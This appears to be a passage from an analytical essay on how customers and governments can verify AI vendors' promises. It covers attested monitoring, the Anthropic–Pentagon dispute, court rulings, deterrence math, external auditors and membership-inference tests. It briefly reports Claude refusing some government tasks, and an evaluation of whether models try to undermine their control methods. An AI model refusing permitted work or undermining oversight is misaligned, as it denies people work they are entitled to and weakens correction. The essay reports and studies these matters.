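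A vendor that keeps no logs can still run a classifier on each request as it passes through. But its staff can't check afterward whether a flag was a false alarm, or review earlier requests when new evidence emerges. A promise to keep no logs may protect a hospital's patient records, but it would also make it harder to catch a customer that was breaking the rules.

Attested monitoring could ease this conflict. The vendor would run the model and the classifier inside a trusted execution environment, which would work like this:

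1. The hardware hashes the model, the classifier and the program that connects them, and signs the result.
2. The customer checks the signature and confirms that the program sends out only what the parties agreed. It then encrypts its requests so that only the protected environment can read them.
3. The classifier reads each request inside the environment and blocks the forbidden ones.
4. The vendor receives a signed count of the flags, without the text.

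If the number of flagged requests were high, the contract could require the customer to show them to an outside auditor, because nobody could tell from the number alone whether they came from a surveillance programme or from a toxicologist's legitimate work.

None of the four vendors that Ansari studied (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) offered attested use of a model through its ordinary interface. Ansari thinks this is achievable within two to three years, because the hardware is already on sale and the main obstacle is which products the vendors choose to offer. Zero-knowledge proofs that a particular model produced an answer would need perhaps five to ten years of research. Neither method would protect a vendor much against a government that runs the model itself. Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms as adequate against such an opponent.

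### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

In August 2025, the *Guardian*, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft had promised its customer confidentiality, but its terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. An earlier review by the company had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

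After the report, Microsoft ordered a second review. Its president, Brad Smith, said in September that the company's privacy commitments had kept it from looking at the customer's content. The reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These records supported parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services.

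Microsoft could see how much storage the customer was using, where it was and which services the customer had bought, but none of that distinguishes recorded phone calls from other large files. The journalists had sources who knew what the files contained, while Microsoft had promised not to inspect them. Control of the hosting let Microsoft end the service quickly once it was convinced, but by then, according to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere.

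### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important dispute over use restrictions so far is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War. Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the company was the first frontier AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

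That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that, as Tillipman describes it, gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. It also required the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this requirement as covering refusals and filters as well as contract terms.

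The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how the country fights, within the law, and that they can't plan an operation around a tool that may not work. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". In a memo of March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation, and that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had stated that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to seek an exception to a restriction. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration,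 Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on its product.

Anthropic based its case partly on what its models could do. In emails to Michael, Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another vendor. But the company considered its limits on these two uses essential to its purpose. Anthropic complained that the Pentagon's last proposed wording had "made virtually no progress"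 towards preventing either use (Fortune, 2026).

At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the Pentagon would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal notice, which Anthropic received on March 4, was narrower and excluded the company from supplying national security systems.

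Anthropic could not have checked whether the Pentagon was following either of its limits. If the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic would have learned about it only if somebody told the company.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the designation. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and most of the published limits refer to existing laws and military policies.

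OpenAI argued that its limits would be easier to enforce than Anthropic's because of how it would deploy the models. The models would run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI would control the filters and could update them, and its staff with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI said this design lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

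On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking them with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

This arrangement makes OpenAI far better able to enforce its restrictions than Anthropic was. Its classifiers can read requests as they arrive, and it can block one immediately. But the classifiers can establish less than the word "verify" suggests. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers, points out that an AI system in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, as a human pilot steers a drone. Keeping models off the drone's own computer therefore doesn't rule out autonomous weapons.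 A classifier might recognise explicit orders to attack, but it could miss a request that only asks what is in an image. With surveillance, a classifier may notice that a user is searching thousands of private messages, but the text may not reveal whether the people are Americans, where the data came from or whether the search was "intentional".

The post also notes that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its filters for outsiders to evaluate them. Even if the filters work well, OpenAI itself verifies compliance, and the public has to trust its account.

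Tillipman thinks the technical controls may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement. The published contract wording largely leaves the government to interpret the law. A right to terminate can't undo a use that has already happened, and it may not be available in practice. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. She also objects to settling questions about surveillance and lethal force in private negotiations. Contracts bind only the parties that sign them, and she wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions.

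Tillipman also rejects the idea that a vendor's restrictions are unusual. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, she explains that when the government buys commercial software on commercial terms, the vendor's usage policy is the normal starting point. She finds it ironic that the Pentagon rejected Anthropic on the grounds that a private company should not constrain the military, then signed an agreement that appears to let OpenAI do so through its filters. OpenAI claims full discretion over those filters, but the contract permits all lawful purposes, and the published terms don't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped the quality of the models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

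### The courts

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the designation under the first statute was baseless. By then, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. Lin also noted that, a day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, Michael had written "we are very close here" about a new contract.

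On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable for three reasons: Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once, and there had been a dispute about whether the contract permitted Claude's use in a military operation then under way. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On the free speech claim, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

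Judge Lin emphasised that Anthropic can't change a model after delivery. Updating Claude requires training a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The appeals court emphasised that a model can arrive with refusals already in it. Both points are true, and testing only partly resolves the problem, since a refusal may appear only in a situation that nobody tried. In one of the incidents the government cited, though, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. When Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

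On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

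### The rule for civilian agencies

The same demand appeared in civilian procurement. In March 2026, before adopting its AI clause for new contracts, the GSA proposed a version that would have required vendors to provide their systems "for any lawful government purpose", including uses the systems are designed to prevent, according to Jacobin's *Trump's Latest AI Contract Clause Scraps Crucial Safeguards*. Tillipman adds that this draft would have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a vendor's "discretionary policies". Under that wording, a vendor whose classifier blocked a lawful request could have been in breach of contract.

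## The view that legal duties and penalties must do the enforcing

Many lawyers expect AI contracts to work like publishing contracts. An author can't count the copies a publisher reports selling, so publishing contracts commonly let the author send an accountant to examine the publisher's accounts. If the figures look false, the author can sue, and a court can order the publisher to hand over its records and make its staff testify. These lawyers argue that an AI developer can easily hide its conduct from a customer but not from its own employees, and that a court can obtain emails, invoices and hard drives.

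### How the law obtains evidence

An audit clause gives the customer a right to inspect without going to court. Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one whenever a company processes personal data on another's behalf. Large cloud vendors often offer a SOC 2 or similar report instead, in which an outside accounting firm assesses their security and confidentiality controls. An accountant can confirm that only authorised staff could open customers' files, but that doesn't establish whether any of them copied the files into a training set.

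Sworn statements put individuals at risk as well as the company, because an executive who knowingly signs a false one commits a crime. In US government contracts, a false claim of compliance can also violate the False Claims Act. The government can recover three times its loss, and a private person who knows about the fraud can sue on its behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity rules in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million. A similar case could plausibly arise over training data, since several people usually know where a dataset came from.

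A lawsuit can give a customer access to more evidence, because in the United States each side must hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. If a company deliberately destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may presume that they were unfavourable to the company, whereas an engineer can conclude little from a missing log. In most civil cases, the customer also only has to show that a breach was more likely than not.

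However, the customer must first make a plausible accusation, which it cannot do if it has seen no sign of a breach. A test of the model's outputs can help even if it is too weak to prove the case, because it may justify a search of the developer's files.

### What decided the cases so far

The largest settlement over AI training data so far, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, depended on records of how Anthropic got its books. Three authors had sued over books that the company copied to train Claude. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, note that the court's 2025 decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour. Judge William Alsup ruled that copyright law permitted training on the books as fair use, but not building a permanent library from pirated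 copies, of which Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The agreement, which received preliminary court approval in September 2025, didn't require Anthropic to destroy any model. The case is relevant to contracts because it depended on how the developer had obtained the text, as a dispute over a no-training clause often would.

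Ertan and colleagues expect later cases to be harder, because developers may admit nothing. They describe a dispute in which the judge can't see the training data and the developer may have reworded the disputed text before training on it. They conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own under those conditions. But assuming that the judge can't see the data is too pessimistic for some American lawsuits, in which the developer's opponents have been able to search it.

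The *New York Times* and other newspapers that sued OpenAI and Microsoft obtained this kind of access, but their experts searched OpenAI's training data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI ran. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of searching, the newspapers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search data on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of it, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone. Their lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

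The same case shows that a court order can override a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The order exempted customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to keep. OpenAI's duty to save new conversations ended that September. In January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld another order requiring OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

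A model's own outputs were central in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, showed that OpenAI's models reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found that the models had memorised the lyrics, reasoning that they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The same reasoning makes verbatim extraction a convincing test. OpenAI appealed.

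### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than the court in *Bartz* and ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites this case, among others, to show that companies often ignore deletion requests. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data it had unlawfully collected from children and to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

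Everalbum had to swear to the FTC in writing, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the photos and the models. The order did not require anyone to test the company's later products for traces of the photos. The FTC can demand further reports and records while the order lasts, normally 20 years, and each violation can cost the company more than $50,000. But if an executive lied and kept a copy of the model on a private drive, the agency would probably find out only if an employee reported it or the model turned up somewhere else.

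Like the NIH's rule for genetic data, an order to delete the whole model at least avoids the problem of proving that unlearning worked.

### When a penalty deters

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it costs more, on average, than it gains. If *G* is the gain from a breach, *q* the chance of being caught and *F* the penalty, the breach doesn't pay when

*q* × *F* > *G*.

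With a gain *G* of $10 million and a chance of detection *q* of 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed $10 million / 0.05 = $200 million. If a technical check raised the chance of detection to 50 percent, the penalty would only have to exceed $20 million. If the company also loses the gain when it is caught, for example because it has to delete the model, the additional penalty only has to exceed *G*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is $190 million at a 5 percent chance of detection.

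Ordinary contract damages are unlikely to be this large. They compensate the customer for its loss, and a company whose documents helped to train a model may struggle to show that it lost anything. The parties can't write a $200 million penalty into the contract, because American courts enforce a sum agreed in advance only if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm. Many contracts also cap liability. Under a cap like the one in Anthropic's commercial terms, a customer that paid $1 million in fees over the previous year could generally recover no more than $1 million. That wouldn't deter a breach worth $10 million to the provider, even if the breach were certain to be detected.

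Statutes can set much higher amounts. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, even if the owner cannot prove a loss. For 480,000 books, the maximum would have been $72 billion, which helps to explain why Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion after winning on the question of training. A customer who can sue only for breach of contract cannot threaten damages on a comparable scale.

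The chance of detection also has to include the chance that someone proves the breach and imposes the penalty. According to a figure that Lin and colleagues cite, 1.3 percent of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. They add that many of those fines were later reduced. Some of the other investigations presumably found nothing wrong, but a company that knows this figure will still discount the maximum fine heavily. The simple formula also leaves out lost customers and harm to a company's reputation, which could easily cost a large AI vendor more than the damages.

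### How much a regulator should audit

A regulator can raise the chance of detection by testing more, but tests cost money. Lin and colleagues examine this trade-off for a regulator that checks whether companies have removed people's data from trained models. In their mathematical model, the company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, measured by *ε*. At *ε* = 0 no trace of the data is left, and at higher values more of its influence may remain. Thorough removal makes the trained model less accurate, which causes a loss of *K**η*<sup>2</sup>/*ε*, where *η* is the share of the training data that the company has to remove and *K* is a constant that depends on the trained model.

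The regulator runs *m* independent tests and fines the company if it fails any of them. Each test misses the remaining influence with probability *e*<sup>−*ε*</sup>, so

chance of detection = 1 − *e*<sup>−*mε*</sup>.

Let *c* be the cost of a test and *F* the fine. One more test raises the expected fine by about *Fε e*<sup>−*mε*</sup>, and the regulator should stop when this falls to *c*. Solving for *m* gives

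*m* = (1/*ε*) ln(*Fε*/*c*),

or no tests at all if *Fε* is less than *c*. Suppose the fine is 20 times the cost of a test. At *ε* = 0.05, the company has removed the data so thoroughly that testing isn't worth the cost. At *ε* = 0.14, the regulator should run about seven tests, with a 64 percent chance of detection. At *ε* = 1, the breach is so obvious that three tests give a 95 percent chance.

The main result follows from this rise and fall. As people ask for more data to be removed, thorough removal reduces the model's accuracy more, so the company removes the data less thoroughly. The regulator should at first respond with more tests. If fines are high, the breaches eventually become so easy to detect that the regulator can run fewer tests. In simulations with a fine of 20 times the cost of a test, this happened once the requests covered 4.5 percent of the training data. If fines are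 low, the regulator should keep adding tests.

In the simulations, raising the fine made less difference the higher it already was. Most of the improvement came by the time the fine was about twice the cost of a test, because removing the last traces of the data reduces the model's accuracy so much. Lin and colleagues also found that a regulator gets better value if it announces in advance how much it will test, although companies may then remove data less thoroughly.

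These results are about value for money, and the regulator in the model counts fines as income. When the regulator cuts back on tests, the company is still removing data less thoroughly than before. The main analysis also leaves out false alarms. If each test wrongly failed a fully compliant company 5 percent of the time, seven independent tests would fail it about 30 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues set the model's constants using a digit classifier with only 7,850 weights, and they assume that the regulator has the most powerful test theoretically possible. The general pattern may well carry over to large language models, but the numbers can't be used to decide how often to audit one.

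### Late remedies and government customers

Legal remedies often arrive long after the breach. By the time a customer has sued, searched the files and won, the developer may have replaced the disputed model several times. A court can order the developer to stop while the case continues, but the customer needs good evidence at the start. Damages may be an adequate remedy for a company whose manuals ended up in a training set, but they do little for patients whose records a model can now reproduce.

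When the customer is a government, it may also decide what the contract allows, as the Pentagon largely does under its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI says the agreement fixes the laws and policies it cites "as they exist today". But Tillipman points out that the Pentagon still interprets them in the moment, and a dispute over a particular use could take months or years to resolve.

The vendor may not have the usual way to bring a dispute. Much of the reporting suggests that the Pentagon's AI deals are "Other Transaction" agreements, which are flexible contracts outside the main federal procurement rules. The law that normally governs contract disputes with the government doesn't cover them, so a vendor has only the procedure it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through another contractor's platform, the restrictions may be spread across several contracts, and the developer may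 be a party to only one. A statute would bind every agency and vendor, but someone would still have to detect a breach.

### Duties to disclose training data

Some laws require developers to produce evidence before any dispute begins. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty took effect in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. In the European Commission's template, developers list the names of large public datasets and the most heavily used web domains, and state whether they trained on data from users of their own services. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission can fine developers from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

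California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a similar summary. It covers the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material.

Neither law requires a list of individual documents, so a customer can't check the summaries for its own files. The summaries are useful mainly because they commit the developer to a public account of its training data. If a developer states that it did not train on its users' data, and an employee or a lawsuit later reveals that it did, the customer can cite a false public statement as well as a breach of contract. Regulators can then act on behalf of thousands of small customers who would never have sued.

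### The outside auditors of December 2026

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee everyone. The accord creates no legal requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding.

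In December the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, agreed that each would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

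The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence, as Desai (2026) correctly points out in *Schellman CEO*. An auditing firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

The auditors' access will therefore depend on what each company agrees to. Anthropic's arrangement is the more open of the two that the companies have described in most detail. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic explained that it can't publish some relevant information, such as details of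 its computing and training, but can show it to evaluators who then report their conclusions.

OpenAI's programme, which it presented as meeting its commitments under the accord, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months inside OpenAI, with limited access, examining whether models try to undermine the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz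 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

These arrangements all concern safety. The accord's controls cover dangerous capabilities and models that break into computer systems, and the assignments Apollo and Transluce describe are about how models behave. A customer that wants to know whether its files went into a training run would need an auditor with a different assignment. Still, the arrangements show that a developer can let outsiders work among its staff and systems without making its secrets public, which weakens the argument that such an inspection is commercially impossible.

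Such access matters because an auditor who sees only a finished model and a folder of policies has to trust the company about everything else. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about safety, on the grounds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs. An auditor without this access would also have to trust a developer's promise about training data, because the developer can leave a dataset off its list. Apollo insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. A customer could put the same right in an audit clause and require the auditor's report to list every record and system the auditor requested but didn't get.

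## Whether tests on unmarked data can keep false accusations rare

Few customers can put an auditor inside a developer's offices, so most have to rely on testing the finished model. If they planted a randomly chosen canary or watermark in their documents, that random choice limits the rate of false accusations. Without such a mark, they need another way to work out how the model would have behaved if the developer had never used the documents. Researchers disagree about whether an outsider can do this reliably.

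### The missing comparison

An auditor can compare the disputed document with other documents, or the suspect model with other models. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), the first approach assumes that the disputed document is interchangeable with documents the developer didn't use. The second assumes that the suspect model is interchangeable with reference models trained without the disputed document.

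Zhang and colleagues argue that neither approach works for commercial models. Outsiders can't repeat the developer's training with the document left out, so they have no proper reference models. Comparing documents takes much less computing, but it measures how often the test wrongly flags other documents, not how often it would wrongly flag the disputed one. Suppose models trained without a disputed article have a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 the other half, depending on chance events during training, while the loss on every other unused article is always 1. An auditor who treats any loss below 0.5 as evidence of use will get no false alarms on the other articles and may conclude that the test never makes mistakes, even though its false positive rate for the disputed article is 50 percent.

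Few articles will be this unusual, but the comparison documents must still resemble the disputed one in every way that affects the model's loss. Researchers have proposed using newer documents, carefully matched documents or unpublished drafts, but Zhang and colleagues reject all three proposals.

Articles published after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. But they mention people and events that are new to the model, which makes them harder to predict. Older articles may therefore have lower losses even if the developer used none of them. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration of this problem. On several published benchmarks, simple classifiers separated the supposedly used texts from the unused ones better than the best membership inference tests did, without using the model at all.

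To reduce this bias, an auditor can compare documents published just before the developer stopped collecting data with documents published just after. One experiment did this with research papers from the month on either side of the cutoff for OpenLLaMA, an open model, and simple classifiers couldn't tell the two groups apart. But this only helps owners whose disputed documents date from just before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. Even if the date is right, the developer may have last copied a newspaper's website a year earlier. The test would then find nothing in the final month's articles, even if the developer had used thousands of older ones.

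The third option, which Maini and colleagues proposed, is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. A final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and Zhang and colleagues add the objection that publishing a text changes other texts. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" just as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer could remove every excerpt of the books from its training data and still train on encyclopaedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. Its model would then predict the published text better than the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, and the auditor would wrongly accuse the developer of using the books. A fair comparison would require changing the name everywhere on the web and then retraining the model.

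This objection is strong for famous books but much weaker for the confidential files that a no-training clause usually protects. If only the customer and its chatbot provider have seen a report, other people can't have reviewed or quoted it.

### How well the tests work with proper reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did the retraining that an outsider can't afford. They trained more than 4,000 models, each with 10 million to one billion weights, on random halves of large collections of web text, then ran LiRA, generally with 128 reference models per test.

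The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In the main comparison, where each model went through its data once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. Repetition made detection easier. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass through the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes through half of it.

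An AUC of about 0.7 is too low to support accusations over single documents. When Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA on a model with 140 million weights, 287 of the 1,000 texts it most confidently identified as training data were not in the model's training data. LiRA still did better than guessing, which would have produced about 500 errors. Verbatim extraction wouldn't have helped, because even the easiest of the 713 correctly identified texts would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90 percent confidence.

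Banaei and colleagues came even closer to the missing comparison. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion weights, using the original data in the original order, except that they replaced 0.2 percent of the training passages with their own documents. These documents came from 7,814 pairs of similar length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one of each pair went into the training data. The comparison model was the one the Allen Institute for AI had already released, which was trained on the same data except for the replaced passages.

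The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once. A document's gain is how much better the new model predicted it than the model's twin did. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4 percent of pairs, and the AUC was 0.767. But at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the test identified only 3.8 percent of the inserted documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised this to 8.8 percent, and also setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 31.4 percent. Even then, the test worked much better on short online posts than on research papers. Without any reference model, no test identified more than 1.6 percent.

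These rates are especially poor when an auditor searches a large archive for the few documents a developer used. If the developer used 200 of 100,000 documents, a test with these rates would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag about 1,000.

As in the earlier experiments, the test worked better on research papers that were repeated in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, it identified 6 percent of papers that appeared once, 41 percent of those that appeared four times, and 79 percent of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each comes from only about 100 pairs. After further training to turn the model into a chat assistant, about 89 percent of the average effect remained.

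### Near-copies in the training data

News agency stories appear on many websites with small changes, and companies reuse the same paragraphs in hundreds of contracts. A developer may therefore have trained on a near-copy of a document without having the document itself.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, tested this case with 200 news stories that had near-copies elsewhere. They fine-tuned 128 versions of a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, and set LiRA's false positive rate to 1 percent using models trained on neither the story nor its near-copies. For models trained on the near-copies but not the story, LiRA wrongly identified the story as training data 99.7 percent of the time. It had few false alarms on stories without near-copies, so the near-copies were clearly the cause. In a second experiment, with Wikipedia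 passages, near-copies raised the false positive rate from 1.4 to 81 percent.

The overall rate depends on how common near-copies are. If π is the share of unused documents that have near-copies in the training data, then

real false positive rate = (1 − π) × rate without near-copies + π × rate with near-copies.

If 20 percent of the unused documents have near-copies, the rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 99.7% ≈ 20.7%.

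A publisher that tests 1,000 unused articles would then make about 207 false accusations instead of the ten it expects.

Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't solve this. Liu and colleagues removed near-copies that shared at least 80 percent of their five-token sequences and retrained the model. The test was set to a false alarm rate of 5 percent, but the looser copies that remained still caused false alarms more than 90 percent of the time.

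A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the test almost useless. In a simpler version of the test, the stricter threshold cut the false positive rate for stories with near-copies from 88 to 5 percent. It also cut the detection rate for training stories without near-copies from 34 percent to zero.

The auditor could instead include the near-copies when training the reference models, but would have to know about many of them. For a story with eight near-copies, the false positive rate was 70 percent when the auditor included one and 19 percent when the auditor included two. It came close to the intended 5 percent only when the auditor included four. Finding half the copies of a widely republished story would be difficult, particularly if some of the websites no longer exist.

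The same experiments strongly support the weaker claim that a test can detect whether a model has seen any near-copy of a story. When the story itself was absent, such a test had an AUC of 0.98. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state whether their claim is about one exact document or a family of similar ones. Auditors who can't rule out near-copies should give no verdict on the exact document and look for the answer in the training data, signed lists or access logs.

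Missed breaches are a problem too, because rewording text before training weakens the signal, as Ertan and colleagues found.

### Why ability is poor evidence of training data

A model's abilities don't prove what data its developer used. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could learn to do this from a book's Wikipedia page.

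The same difficulty arises when a developer promises to leave out a whole subject. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above the 33 percent scored by its predecessor, Kimi K3. If Moonshot had promised a customer that it would leave this material out, an auditor might have mistaken the 81 percent for evidence of a breach.

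But the score doesn't show that a model can learn to hack without any such material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, which included much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot may have removed the material only from that later stage. The model's skill could come from general programming ability, attack material in the base model's original data, or both.

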